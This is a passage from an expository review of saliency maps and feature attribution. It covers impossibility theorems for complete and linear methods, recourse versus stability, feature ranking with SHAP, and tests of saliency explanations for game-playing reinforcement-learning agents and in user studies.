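For images, the zero point is usually a convention. Programs often rescale pixel values before a network receives them, so 0 can be black, white or some shade in between. Anyone who publishes a map with a "zero baseline" should state the baseline's colour.

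### What agreement, averaging and smoother training can repair

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different attribution methods agree, with an adjustable setting for how much disagreement remains. This could spare data scientists some confusion, but agreement alone is weak evidence that the attributions are right. For the emergency brake, the gradient and occlusion each assigned 0 to both detectors, even though the car can't brake without them.

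*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) splits the data into regions where attribution methods disagree less, without changing the model. Its example includes the term $3x_1x_2$, where $x_2$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Suppose both features are 1, so the term equals 3. A method that averages over $x_2$ when measuring the effect of $x_1$ gives it 0, because 3 and −3 cancel out. A method that keeps $x_2$ fixed at 1 gives 3, and Shapley values give 1.5. Among cases where $x_2 = 1$, however, the term is $3x_1$, and all three methods give 3. This seems more useful than forcing agreement, because the split also shows the user that the effect of $x_1$ depends on $x_2$. The approach suits tables with a few meaningful columns better than images, where a region defined by the value of one pixel would mean little.

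Averaging the scores of different methods is harder to justify. The average of the gradient's 0 and Integrated Gradients' 0.5 is 0.25, which doesn't measure what either method measures. Averaging one method over nearby inputs, as SmoothGrad does, at least has a clear meaning. If both of the brake's signals are 0.5, about half of the noisy copies fall below the point where braking levels off, so each detector's average gradient is about 0.5. That describes the neighbourhood well, although the gradient is 1 on one side of that point and 0 on the other. Sarpong and Commey see a trade-off between fidelity to the model at one input and fidelity over the area around it. Averaging also can't fix a bad comparison. In Kindermans and colleagues' experiment, SmoothGrad maps changed after the shift whenever the underlying method's maps did.

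Another option is to train a smoother model. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, show why this should help, using a model with one layer and weights $w$. If $\phi$ is the gradient map and $C$ is the greatest curvature of the layer's response, then for two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\| \le C\,\|w\|^2\,\|x' - x\|.$$

When the response bends gently, a small change in the input can't change the map much. The emergency brake's response has a sharp corner where braking levels off, so no finite $C$ works for it.

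Bhusal and colleagues tried *adversarial training*, which trains a network on images with small changes chosen to cause as many mistakes as possible. The attribution maps became more concentrated and more robust to noise added to the images. But they became less stable on a measure that compares changes in the map with changes in the model's output. Blurring the network's inner feature maps during training restored some of that stability. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and the stability measure for gradient maps. Lower scores on the stability measure are better.

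| Training | Accuracy, clothing images | Instability, clothing images | Accuracy, photographs | Instability, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9% | 11.03 | 96.3% | 2.74 |
| Adversarial | 79.9% | 13.12 | 70.8% | 2.88 |
| Adversarial with blurring | 80.3% | 11.77 | 66.6% | 2.77 |

Ordinary training still did best on this measure, and almost 30 points of accuracy on photographs is a lot to lose for tidier maps. In a study with 65 participants, people rated the maps from the blurred networks as more sufficient and trustworthy, but those ratings are only evidence that the maps look plausible. The new maps also describe the retrained network, so they can't explain the original network's decisions. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* instead makes changing the model the goal, training the network to rely on matching evidence when an image is transformed.

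Even a very stable map can be wrong. In the flood study, filling patches with the darkest value gave much the same pattern in every group of scenes, with land ranked above water. Schlegel and Hänsch tested these maps by replacing regions of each image, starting with the highest-ranked, and tracking how well the predicted water overlapped with the real water. If the maps had been faithful, the overlap should have dropped sharply early on, but it started at about 0.8 out of 1 and fell slowly. In four of the five groups of scenes, the sharp drop came only after the researchers had replaced between 60% and 95% of the ranked regions.

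Maps made with the average value of land did far better in scenes with only tiny spots of water, where the overlap fell to about 0.3 after the first 10% was replaced. But in three of the five groups, they also ranked land first and did nearly as badly as the others. The test itself also needed replacement values. Schlegel and Hänsch first used random noise, but the network classified the noise as water, so they replaced water with average land and land with average water.

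## What has been proved about the limits of attribution?

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for some common questions, a better method or better settings can't fix misleading scores as long as the method is both complete and linear. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are complete, because their scores add up to the output's difference from the baseline, and linear, because averaging two models averages their scores.

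### Two lenders, one score

Suppose two lenders' models each rate applicants on a single feature $x$, the amount of credit the applicant uses, scaled so that 0 means none and 1 is a particular applicant's current amount. The first model is $f(x) = x$. The second, $g$, rises in a straight line to 2 at $x = 0.5$, falls to 1 at $x = 1$ and keeps falling.

| | First lender, $f$ | Second lender, $g$ |
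|---|---|---|
| Rating at $x = 0$ | 0 | 0 |
| Rating at $x = 0.5$ | 0.5 | 2 |
| Rating at $x = 1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Rating at $x = 1.1$ | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Gradient at $x = 1$ | 1 | −2 |
| Integrated Gradients from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |

Integrated Gradients averages the slope from 0 to 1. For $g$, the slope is 4 on the first half and −2 on the second, so the average is 1, the same as for $f$. Every other complete method also gives 1 for both because, with one feature and a baseline of 0, the score must equal the rating at 1 minus the rating at 0.

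An applicant who sees this score and borrows slightly more will raise their rating with the first lender and lower it with the second. The score is accurate, since both ratings are 1 higher than they would be with no credit at all, but the applicant can't use it to work out whether borrowing slightly more would help.

### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test about how the model behaves near an input. The applicant might ask, for example, whether a little more credit would raise their rating. The user answers yes or no by applying some rule, which may involve chance, to the attribution. *Sensitivity* is the probability of answering yes when the truth is yes, and *specificity* is the probability of answering no when the truth is no. Both are worst cases over all the models that the user considers possible.

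Someone who ignores the attribution and answers yes 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. Guessing always gives a total of 1. The theorem is that no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee more:

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

The two lenders show why. Both models get a score of 1, so however a user interprets that score, they answer yes with the same probability $p$ for both. The user's sensitivity can't be higher than $p$, because yes is the right answer for $f$, and their specificity can't be higher than $1 - p$, because no is the right answer for $g$.

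This example needs only completeness. With several features, completeness fixes only the total, and linearity helps determine the individual scores. For example, in a model that adds up a separate function of each feature, Integrated Gradients and SHAP score each feature by how much its function has changed from the baseline. Someone could then add a rise and fall like the second lender's to any one of those functions without changing the scores.

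The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the class of possible models has to be rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input doesn't determine its behaviour further away. Neural networks easily satisfy this. Second, the baseline has to lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question. Otherwise a model like $g$ could not make up the difference before it reaches the applicant.

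The theorem assumes completeness and linearity, which Integrated Gradients and SHAP both satisfy. It rules out a guarantee that users can infer a model's local behaviour from the scores. Later papers sometimes misstate this result. For example, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) write in *The Attribution Impossibility* that it shows completeness and linearity can't coexist.

### Recourse and spurious features

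The applicant wants *recourse*, a change they could make to get a better decision. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the theorem covers both this task and detecting spurious features, which means checking whether the model responds to a feature it should ignore.

Two more models show how the second task goes wrong. One rises to 1 at $x = 0.5$ and then stays flat, so its attribution is 1, although small changes around $x = 1$ have no effect. The other rises to 1 at $x = 0.5$ and returns to 0 at $x = 1$, so its attribution is 0, although its slope there is −2. An auditor who cleared every feature with a score of 0 would clear this one. In the earlier vibration sensor example, the scores were faithful and the engineer had to avoid misreading them, but here no reading of the score would be reliable.

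The theorem concerns behaviour near the input, so it matters less for a feature that is either present or absent. If the only feature is a watermark and the baseline is the same picture without it, a complete score equals the effect of removing the watermark. With more features, the score and the effect of removal can differ, as they did for the emergency brake, where each detector scored 0.5 but disconnecting either one changed nothing.

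A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the problem occurs in real models. The quadratic $3x - 2x^2$ has the same problem as the second lender's model, which may look contrived. The quadratic equals 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$, so the attribution is 1, even though the slope at $x = 1$ is −1.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments with trained networks. Running a network on altered inputs shows whether the conclusions users would draw from attributions are right. On questions about recourse and spurious features, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were often about as good as guessing. This is the more worrying result in practice, because the networks had learned from data and weren't designed to defeat an explanation.

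### Asking the model directly

The applicant could skip the attribution and run the model at $x = 1.1$, which would answer the question with one extra query per lender. More generally, when a user can define the question precisely, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on points sampled from a chosen neighbourhood and looking at the outputs. They show that this simple approach can outperform complex attribution methods.

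The number of random queries needed depends on how rare the behaviour is. If a twentieth of the neighbourhood would reveal it, 59 queries have a 95% chance of landing there at least once. If the rating falls only when ten features are all in the upper half of their ranges, about one point in 1,024 qualifies. The same 95% chance then takes roughly 3,000 queries, and each additional feature doubles that number.

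Bilodeau and colleagues prove guarantees for direct querying in which the number of queries also grows exponentially with the number of features in the question. A few thousand queries are practical for a small credit model but tedious for a large network. Direct querying is impractical for a question about arbitrary combinations of 10,000 pixels, but questions about one feature, or a few patches that a person has chosen, still need few queries.

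A user who queries the model must also decide which changes to the input are relevant. An applicant can't become ten years younger, and a radiologist may not care how a network responds to an X-ray that no patient could produce. Choosing a baseline for an attribution method involves similar decisions, but they are easier to overlook.

### When the slope is enough

The theorem does not apply to linear models. If a rating is a weighted sum of features, a complete score for each feature is its weight times its distance from the baseline. Dividing the score by that distance gives the weight, which is correct for every input.

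The gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it either, and it does tell the two lenders apart. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it gives the right answer for sufficiently small changes. How small depends on how sharply the model bends. If the slope changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of $x$, the gradient predicts the direction of the output correctly for any change smaller than

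$$\frac{2\,|f'(x)|}{\beta}.$$

For $3x - 2x^2$ at $x = 1$, the output is 1, the slope is −1 and $\beta$ is 4, so the limit is 0.5. Reducing $x$ by less than 0.5 raises the output, as the gradient predicts. Reducing it by exactly 0.5 leaves the output at 1, and any larger reduction lowers it below 1.

A user who doesn't know $\beta$ can't use this limit. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, base their theory on this kind of background knowledge. They start with all the functions that the model might be, keep those that match its prediction for one input, and then keep only those that would also get the same explanation. An explanation is *informative* if, on some random samples of other inputs, the last group can produce fewer patterns of predictions than the group before it. This requirement is weak, since ruling out some behaviour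 in a tiny region around the input is enough.

Gradients fail even this test if the model could be any differentiable function. For example, the output of $x + 0.001\sin(5000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.001, but its slope swings between −4 and 6, so we can learn almost nothing about the next applicant from the gradient at a single point. Integrated Gradients from 0 to 1 averages out the ripples and gives about 1, which is the useful answer here. Gradients become informative when we know limits on both the slope and how quickly it changes. This is consistent with Bilodeau and colleagues, because without such limits a "sufficiently small" change may be too small to matter.

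SHAP values fail to narrow down the behaviour of decision trees of unlimited depth. A prediction's SHAP values depend on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with the input. A deep enough tree can enclose any finite set of other points in boxes small enough to exclude all points that share a feature value with the input, and its outputs inside those boxes can be anything. A tree with at most $K$ levels of splits has at most $2^K$ different outputs, so it can't give each point in a large enough set its own box, and SHAP values then do narrow down its behaviour.

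Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of gradient or SHAP explanations remains uninformative for these complex classes, even if whoever supplies them is honest and computes them perfectly. Their theory covers tabular data, not images or text. It also requires a user to rule out behaviours with certainty, whereas an engineer may reasonably judge it unlikely that a trained model is full of tiny boxes. They leave a probabilistic version for later work, and accept that explanations are still useful for exploring data and debugging code.

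### No free lunch

Some attribution methods do better than others on a given question, but none is best overall. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show why in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*. They prove that eight methods, including LIME, occlusion, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Kernel SHAP, each fit a linear model to the network over some neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure the error. Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT don't fit this description.

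For the second lender's model, the gradient at $x = 1$ gives the line $3 - 2x$, which matches $g$ exactly between 0.5 and 1. At $x = 0$, however, the line predicts a rating of 3, when the true rating is 0. Even the best straight line for the whole range, $x + 0.75$, is off by 0.75 at both ends and in the middle.

Han and colleagues' "no free lunch" theorem generalises this. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any simple model can achieve over all inputs, which is 0.75 for $g$ between 0 and 1. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst error is at least $d$ in another. This is because, by the definition of $d$, every simple model has an error of at least $d$ on some input, and so also in any neighbourhood that contains that input.

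If the network is linear, $d$ is 0 and the theorem imposes no limit. For other networks, the bad neighbourhood may be far from any input the user cares about, so the theorem is less damaging than its name suggests. It is mainly a reason to choose the neighbourhood before the method, because which explanation is best depends on the neighbourhood.

### Recourse against stability

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem leaves open whether a method without completeness could provide recourse reliably. One can, but it sometimes has to give very different advice to nearly identical people. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that there are continuous models for which no attribution method of any kind can do both of the following:

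- point every user towards a change that would help them, whenever they are able to make one;
- change only gradually as the input changes.

The main illustration is $f(x) = x^2$. Suppose users want to raise the output by at least 0.25 and can move up to 1 in either direction. Users with $x$ above 0.375 have to move right, and those with $x$ below −0.375 have to move left. In between, both directions work. A score that changes continuously with $x$ has to pass from negative to positive somewhere in that middle region, and where it crosses 0 it gives the user no direction, although either would work.

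A simple example demonstrates the problem with saliency maps. A program accepts a profile picture only if the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background is large enough. For one rejected picture, the maps from LIME, SHAP and gradient methods were all flat, so following them would have changed nothing. The user could have fixed the picture by darkening the background.

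Fokkema and colleagues would give up stability before recourse, since recourse is the purpose of the explanation. They also suggest offering users a set of possible changes instead of a single map. That seems better, because the conflict arises when a single map has to represent two good options. There is no conflict if the acceptable inputs form a region without dents or holes, as they do for a linear classifier, because the shortest route into that region is always unique and changes gradually.

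### Ranking and discarding features

Many users want only a ranking of features. Caraker and colleagues proved that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can at once be faithful to each model, stay the same when the model is retrained, and place every feature above or below every other. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. Their title uses "complete" for the last property, a meaning unrelated to scores adding up.

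The proof uses features that carry much the same information, as income and debt-to-income ratio often do. One training run may produce a model that relies more on income, and the next a model that relies more on the ratio. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one model and second for the other, so it can't also be stable, which would require the same order for both. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that were unstable in this way.

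Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models, averaging their SHAP scores, and reporting a tie where the features are interchangeable. This suits a scientist who wants to know which measurements matter in general, but it is less suitable for a rejected applicant, because only one of those models made the decision, and it may have relied almost entirely on income.

Some people use low scores to decide which features to drop. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2025) points out that features with no influence on a prediction can get higher SHAP scores than the most influential ones, so a low score may be a poor reason to drop a feature. It traces the problem to SHAP's theoretical foundations rather than to particular software. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) construct a model whose data lie on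 a ring, with two features as coordinates. The first feature's SHAP value is 0 at every point on the ring, although the model's output clearly depends on that feature. This happens because SHAP mixes feature values from different points, which often produces combinations off the ring, and they chose the model's outputs there to cancel the feature's effect.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found a fix, which is to shuffle each column of the data table separately before computing the scores, so that the rows include combinations the original data lacked. They prove that if a feature's average absolute score is then close to 0, removing the feature has little effect on the predictions for the shuffled data. The guarantee holds for Kernel SHAP's estimates even when they are far from the exact values. The method is conservative, since it can keep a feature that matters only for combinations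 that never occur.

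## What do saliency maps reveal about an agent that acts over time?

A saliency map covers a single choice, but an agent may take thousands of actions in one game, any of them for a reward that comes much later. Researchers still use these maps to support claims about whole strategies, such as that an agent is aiming at a target or has memorised a route, and they have rarely tested those claims.

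### Blurring the screen

Greydanus and colleagues studied agents with two outputs. The policy output gives every available action a score, which the agent converts into probabilities. The *value estimate* is a single number, the agent's prediction of how much reward it will collect from this moment on. To map either output, a program blurs one small round patch of the current frame at a time and records how much the output changes. The patch moves in steps of five pixels, so a screen of 80 by 80 pixels takes 256 blurred frames.

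Let $I$ be the frames so far, and $I'$ the same frames with a blurred patch in the latest one. If $\pi$ stands for the action scores and $V$ for the value estimate, the patch's scores on the two maps are

$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\pi(I) - \pi(I')\|^2, \qquad S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(V(I) - V(I')\big)^2.$$

Suppose an agent playing Pong gives "up" a score of 3 and "down" a score of 1. If blurring the ball changes both scores to 2, the ball gets a saliency of ½(1² + 1²) = 1 on the policy map. Squaring removes the sign of each change, so the map doesn't show whether the ball counted for "up" or against it.

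The earlier frames stay sharp, and these agents also have a memory, so a map can miss information that the agent already has. Just before its winning shot, one Pong agent's map highlighted the agent's own paddle and little else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues infer that the ball and the opponent move so predictably that the agent hardly needs to check them, and that it had learned a series of moves that beats this particular opponent. But the agent might also have been following the ball from memory. When the researchers shrank the memory's values by 1%, the policy changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. They concede that any disturbance might have its largest effect at that moment.

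### Isolating one action

The policy map combines the changes in all the actions' scores, so it can highlight objects that have nothing to do with the action the agent took. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a chess position where White moves a bishop to trap Black's queen and rook. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but older methods highlight it because removing it makes every white move worse.

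Their method, SARFA, uses *Q-values*. The Q-value $Q(a)$ is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action $a$ now. SARFA converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, $P(a) = e^{Q(a)} / \sum_b e^{Q(b)}$, and measures how far the chosen action's share falls when an object disappears. This fall is $\Delta p$. The method also checks whether removing the object changes how the other actions compare with each other. If $D$ is the size of that change (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities), then $K = 1/(1 + D)$, and the object's score is

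$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}.$$

Suppose a car can brake, swerve or carry on, with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, so it brakes. Removing one object at a time might have these effects:

| Object removed | New Q-values (brake, swerve, carry on) | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging station ahead | 1, 0, −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stop sign | 0, 1, 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Cyclist in the next lane | 2, 3, 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

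The charging station is worth the same whatever the car does, so it correctly scores 0, although a map of the value estimate would highlight it. SARFA also lowers the cyclist's score, though only slightly in this example, because removing the cyclist mostly makes swerving more attractive. But someone who asks why the car braked instead of swerving needs to know about the cyclist.

Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 fairly strong players. The players solved 72% of the puzzles with SARFA maps, 57% with no map, 41% with maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method, and 25% with maps from Iyer and colleagues' method. The Greydanus maps often highlighted pieces unrelated to the solution. Puri and colleagues describe the Iyer maps as marginally better than none, which doesn't match the 25% figure. All the maps came from Stockfish, a chess program that had already found the right move,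 so a good map gave the players a hint. The result shows that focused highlights make useful hints, but not that the players understood how Stockfish chooses its moves.

### Spotting an agent that relies on the wrong cue

Greydanus and colleagues also tested whether saliency maps could expose a shortcut. They trained agents to copy an expert player and added a few "hint pixels" to the top of every frame. These pixels indicated the expert's most likely move for some agents and were random for the control agents. All the agents eventually played at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play.

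The maps clearly differed between the two kinds of agent. Both had hint pixels on the screen, so a method that highlighted anything conspicuous would have highlighted them for both. This is better evidence that the maps depend on what the network has learned than Clark and colleagues found with watermarks, although the methods and networks were different.

The researchers then showed 31 students videos of two agents playing Breakout, first without maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy.

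| Answer | Video only | Video with maps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that used the hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| The control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

With the maps, about two thirds of the students also named the hint pixels as the main information the first agent used. This is encouraging, but the number of right answers about robustness rose only from 11 to 18, and the study had no control group that watched the plain videos twice. The task was also very easy, because the hint pixels were well away from the ball, paddle and bricks, and the students could compare a bad agent with a good one. An engineer usually has one agent and doesn't know what is wrong with it.

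### The Breakout tunnel

In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Strong agents often knock a tunnel through the wall. The ball then gets behind it and scores quickly by bouncing between the bricks and the ceiling. This tunnelling looks like a plan, and it became one of the best-known examples of agent behaviour that people explain in human terms.

Greydanus and colleagues expected possible tunnel sites to stand out on the maps from early in the game. Instead, the map of the value estimate stayed fairly blank, then within 20 frames began to highlight the far left of the wall and continued to for the next 70. They concluded that the agent enters a "tunneling mode" in a single frame and leaves it when the tunnel is finished. Other researchers saw highlights at the end of a completed tunnel and suggested that the agent regarded shooting the ball through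 it as a good strategy.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested the idea that Breakout agents learn to aim at tunnels. They reasoned that if an agent has learned this, the highlight should follow the tunnel when it moves. They trained their own agent and used ToyBox, a rebuilt set of Atari games that lets researchers position every object. In the original frame, the map strongly highlighted the tunnel. When they shifted the wall sideways, the highlight weakened as the tunnel moved left and strengthened as it moved right. It also changed when they mirrored only the bricks, and when they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together. The fully mirrored scene had the same tunnel in the same position relative to the ball and paddle, so neither the tunnel nor its relative position could explain the original highlight. The tunnel's location on the screen evidently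 mattered.

This rules out reading a highlighted tunnel as a sign that an agent has learned to aim at tunnels in general. The agent may still have learned to aim at a gap in one particular place, perhaps where its own play usually opens one. The experiment compared maps but didn't count how often the agent hit the ball towards the relocated tunnel, so an agent that aimed perfectly but had an unfaithful map could have produced the same result.

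Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about agents. These papers made 46 claims, all of which treated the highlighted area as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only 3 came with any further evidence. One paper reported that an agent in a racing game "celebrates in advance" because its highlights moved from the cars to the mileage counter near the end of a stage. Another claimed that an agent shot a diver because it mistook the diver for an enemy. It is hard to think of an observation that would disprove this explanation.

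One of the three tested claims was that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its routes. Researchers tested this simply, by putting an extra pellet beside a familiar route, and the agent went past without eating it.

### Amidar

Atrey and colleagues' other two case studies use Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player has to travel along every passage while avoiding enemies. Their agent's saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. The game runs the same way every time, so the agent might have been using the score to keep track of its place on a familiar route.

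To test this, they either reset the displayed score to 0 every so often, replaced it with random numbers, fixed it for the whole game, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent played worse to varying degrees, usually because it died early, but the highlight on the score stayed much the same. Across three kinds of saliency map, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in the highlight was between −0.10 and 0.29.

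The highlight correctly marked the score as something that affected how the agent played, since changing the score changed its play. But the highlight's strength didn't reliably predict how much the agent's play would suffer, and it couldn't show whether the agent used the score as a place marker or in some other way.

In the other case study, the saliency maps seemed to highlight enemies as they approached the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. Atrey and colleagues measured the relationship between distance and saliency over 1,000 frames, then moved the enemies closer or further away. They report no real relationship, but with the blur method, their figures show a weak one in ordinary play. The correlations for the five enemies were between −0.19 and −0.32, so nearer enemies were slightly more prominent. When the researchers moved the enemies,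 the correlations were between −0.13 and 0.13, with no consistent direction. The original pattern may have come from something else that varied with distance during the game, such as the enemies' location on the screen.

### Changing pixels and changing the game

Blurring the bricks around a tunnel changes the picture but not the game. As with other forms of occlusion, the blurred picture is unlike the training data. The blur also doesn't correspond to any particular change in the game, such as a tunnel closing or moving. Atrey and colleagues call this kind of change to the picture a *distortion*.

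ToyBox moves a tunnel by changing the underlying game state and redrawing the screen from it, so the result is still a tunnel, drawn by the game's own rules. A researcher can therefore test a claim about tunnels, whereas blurring part of the screen tests only the influence of those pixels. The change must affect only what the researcher wants to test, though. Moving the player's figure to find out whether a nearby enemy matters would also change the figure's distance from every other object.

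Changing the game doesn't remove the problem of unfamiliar inputs. A score that counts down from 3,000 never occurs in normal play, so an agent might play badly only because it has never seen such numbers.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but can't explain it without further tests. Greydanus and colleagues' work on Ms. Pac-Man is a good example of exploration. Their agents kept running into ghosts, and the maps highlighted the corridors but not the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the reward function, and they found that being caught by a ghost gave a reward of 0 rather than a penalty. Anyone can verify this by reading the reward function, without relying on the map.

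### Measuring saliency during training

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* measures saliency maps instead of judging them by eye. Throughout training, the researchers used the same 50 frames to calculate the share of saliency that fell on each object, such as the ball, the paddle and the bricks. Because the edges and colours in the frames never changed, any change in the shares had to come from the network.

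In agents trained on Breakout with each of four standard learning algorithms, saliency first shifted from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle, before the agents' results had noticeably improved. The bricks' share of saliency later rose to about 60% for DQN and QR-DQN, which learn by replaying stored experience, but stayed at about 20% for A2C and PPO, which don't.

The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the score display and the surrounding wall, which had received little saliency, made no measurable difference to any of them. This is much stronger evidence than an explanation based on a few frames, because the maps implied which agents would fail and the experiment could have shown otherwise. The other saliency methods they tried also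 showed the heavy reliance on bricks.

A version of Pong with two balls gave a similar result. One ball earned no reward but still received some saliency, and when agents could reach only one of the two, they sometimes went for the unrewarded one.

A third experiment provides less direct evidence. Agents controlled a simulated arm that had to press whichever button matched the colour on a screen. They relied more on information about the arm's joints than on vision, which suggested that they had memorised where the buttons were. When the researchers trained new agents with buttons that moved around, the buttons received more saliency. That fits the explanation, but moving the buttons for the *original* agents would have tested it more directly.

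The method works only if someone defines the objects in advance. It can also miss relationships between objects, such as the distance between the ball and the paddle, which may affect the agent's actions more than either object alone.

### Do the maps help people understand agents?

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) showed 124 people with no AI training an agent playing a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack one of four areas of the map, and the participants predicted its choice before seeing it. One group got no explanation, one got saliency maps, one got *reward bars*, and one got both. Reward bars show how much the agent expects an action to gain or lose in each category, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one.

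At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. People who had seen both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than people who had seen neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers compared everyone who had seen reward bars with everyone who hadn't, the bars also made a significant difference (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was inconclusive (p = 0.086).

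Saliency maps and reward bars helped people notice different things. The agent greatly overestimated the penalties it would get for harming its friends, and all eight people who spotted this had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps.

The predictions were less encouraging, because no group improved over time. Participants saw the explanation only after each prediction, so a better score would have meant that they had learned something general about the agent. At three of the decision points, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. People with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined, and some complained that there was too much to take in.

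Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, overlaid saliency maps on half of a set of short video summaries of three Pac-Man agents. One agent played for the normal score, one got rewards only for eating power pills, and one got an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. Each summary had five clips, chosen either at random or by an algorithm that looks for varied moments when the choice of action matters.

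In the study, 134 people described each agent's strategy, named the objects that mattered most to it, and chose which of two agents they would want to play on their behalf. Choosing the clips well made people better both at describing the agents and at choosing between them. Saliency maps made no significant difference in most cases, although the researchers had expected them to help with both. There was some evidence that the maps served their purpose of helping people identify the information an agent relied on.

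### Rival explanations

An agent may take hundreds of actions to reach a goal, and *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that engineers could read an explanation of every action and still struggle to see the larger plan. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) therefore asked people to identify the agent's goal. The researchers trained Ms. Pac-Man agents to pursue one of four goals: eat dots, eat power pills and ghosts, survive, or lose a life as fast as possible. They then showed 100 participants a moment from a game with one of four explanations. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

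| Explanation | Correct goal | Average rating for understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map (SARFA) | 22.5% | 3.23 |

With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. For the agent that was trying to die, most often people chose "eat dots". Participants seem to have judged which objects would matter to *them* if they had each goal, but the network relied on different objects. Confident answers were hardly more accurate. People who were "very confident" in an answer based on a map were right 24.4% of the time. They rated the sentence almost as highly as the video, though with the sentence they did little better than guessing.

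The comparison is somewhat unfair to saliency maps. SARFA is meant to explain the next action, and a map of one frame contains far less information about a goal than a video of the agent pursuing it. Towers also helped develop the two most successful explanations. Even so, an engineer who wants to know what an agent is trying to do should probably watch recordings of it before looking at maps.

Another approach uses a *world model*, a network that predicts how the agent's surroundings will change after an action. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, trained one to run in reverse. Given the action a user wanted instead, it generates a picture of what the surroundings should have looked like for the agent to take that action. In their study, a simulated robot failed to make coffee because someone had moved, blocked or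 removed an object. The 37 participants who saw the generated pictures identified the problem 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the 33 who saw only the video and snapshots.

This was a large improvement, and the pictures didn't slow people down. But the study had no group with saliency maps, so it can't show which kind of explanation is better. The researchers had deliberately trained agents that couldn't cope with changes, in a world where each failure had a single cause. Participants could find a missing object by comparing the expected picture with the real one. A saliency map can't highlight an object that isn't there, so it would be little help with the same failure.

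The cause of an action sometimes lies several steps back. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) describes a benchmark that scores earlier steps instead of parts of the current input. A model receives a record of an agent's steps before an action and must pick the earliest step that committed the agent to that action, along with the later steps that connect the two. For the self-driving car that misread a speed sign and crashed after hitting a bump, the right answer would be the misreading, which a saliency map of the last frame before the crash could easily miss.

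## Do saliency maps help people understand a model or decide better with it?

Saliency maps had mixed results in helping people understand game-playing agents, and the results for photographs and medical scans are just as mixed. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images, all of which measured how well people did at a task. Of the 47 studies that included a comparison without explanations, 55.3% found some benefit, 29.8% found some cost and 70.2% found some null effect (no clear difference).

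These figures add up to more than 100% because one study can find a benefit for some images and no difference for others. They also leave out effect size, so a study where maps helped everyone counts the same as one where they helped in a single condition. Only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis, so some of the benefits and drawbacks may be due to chance.

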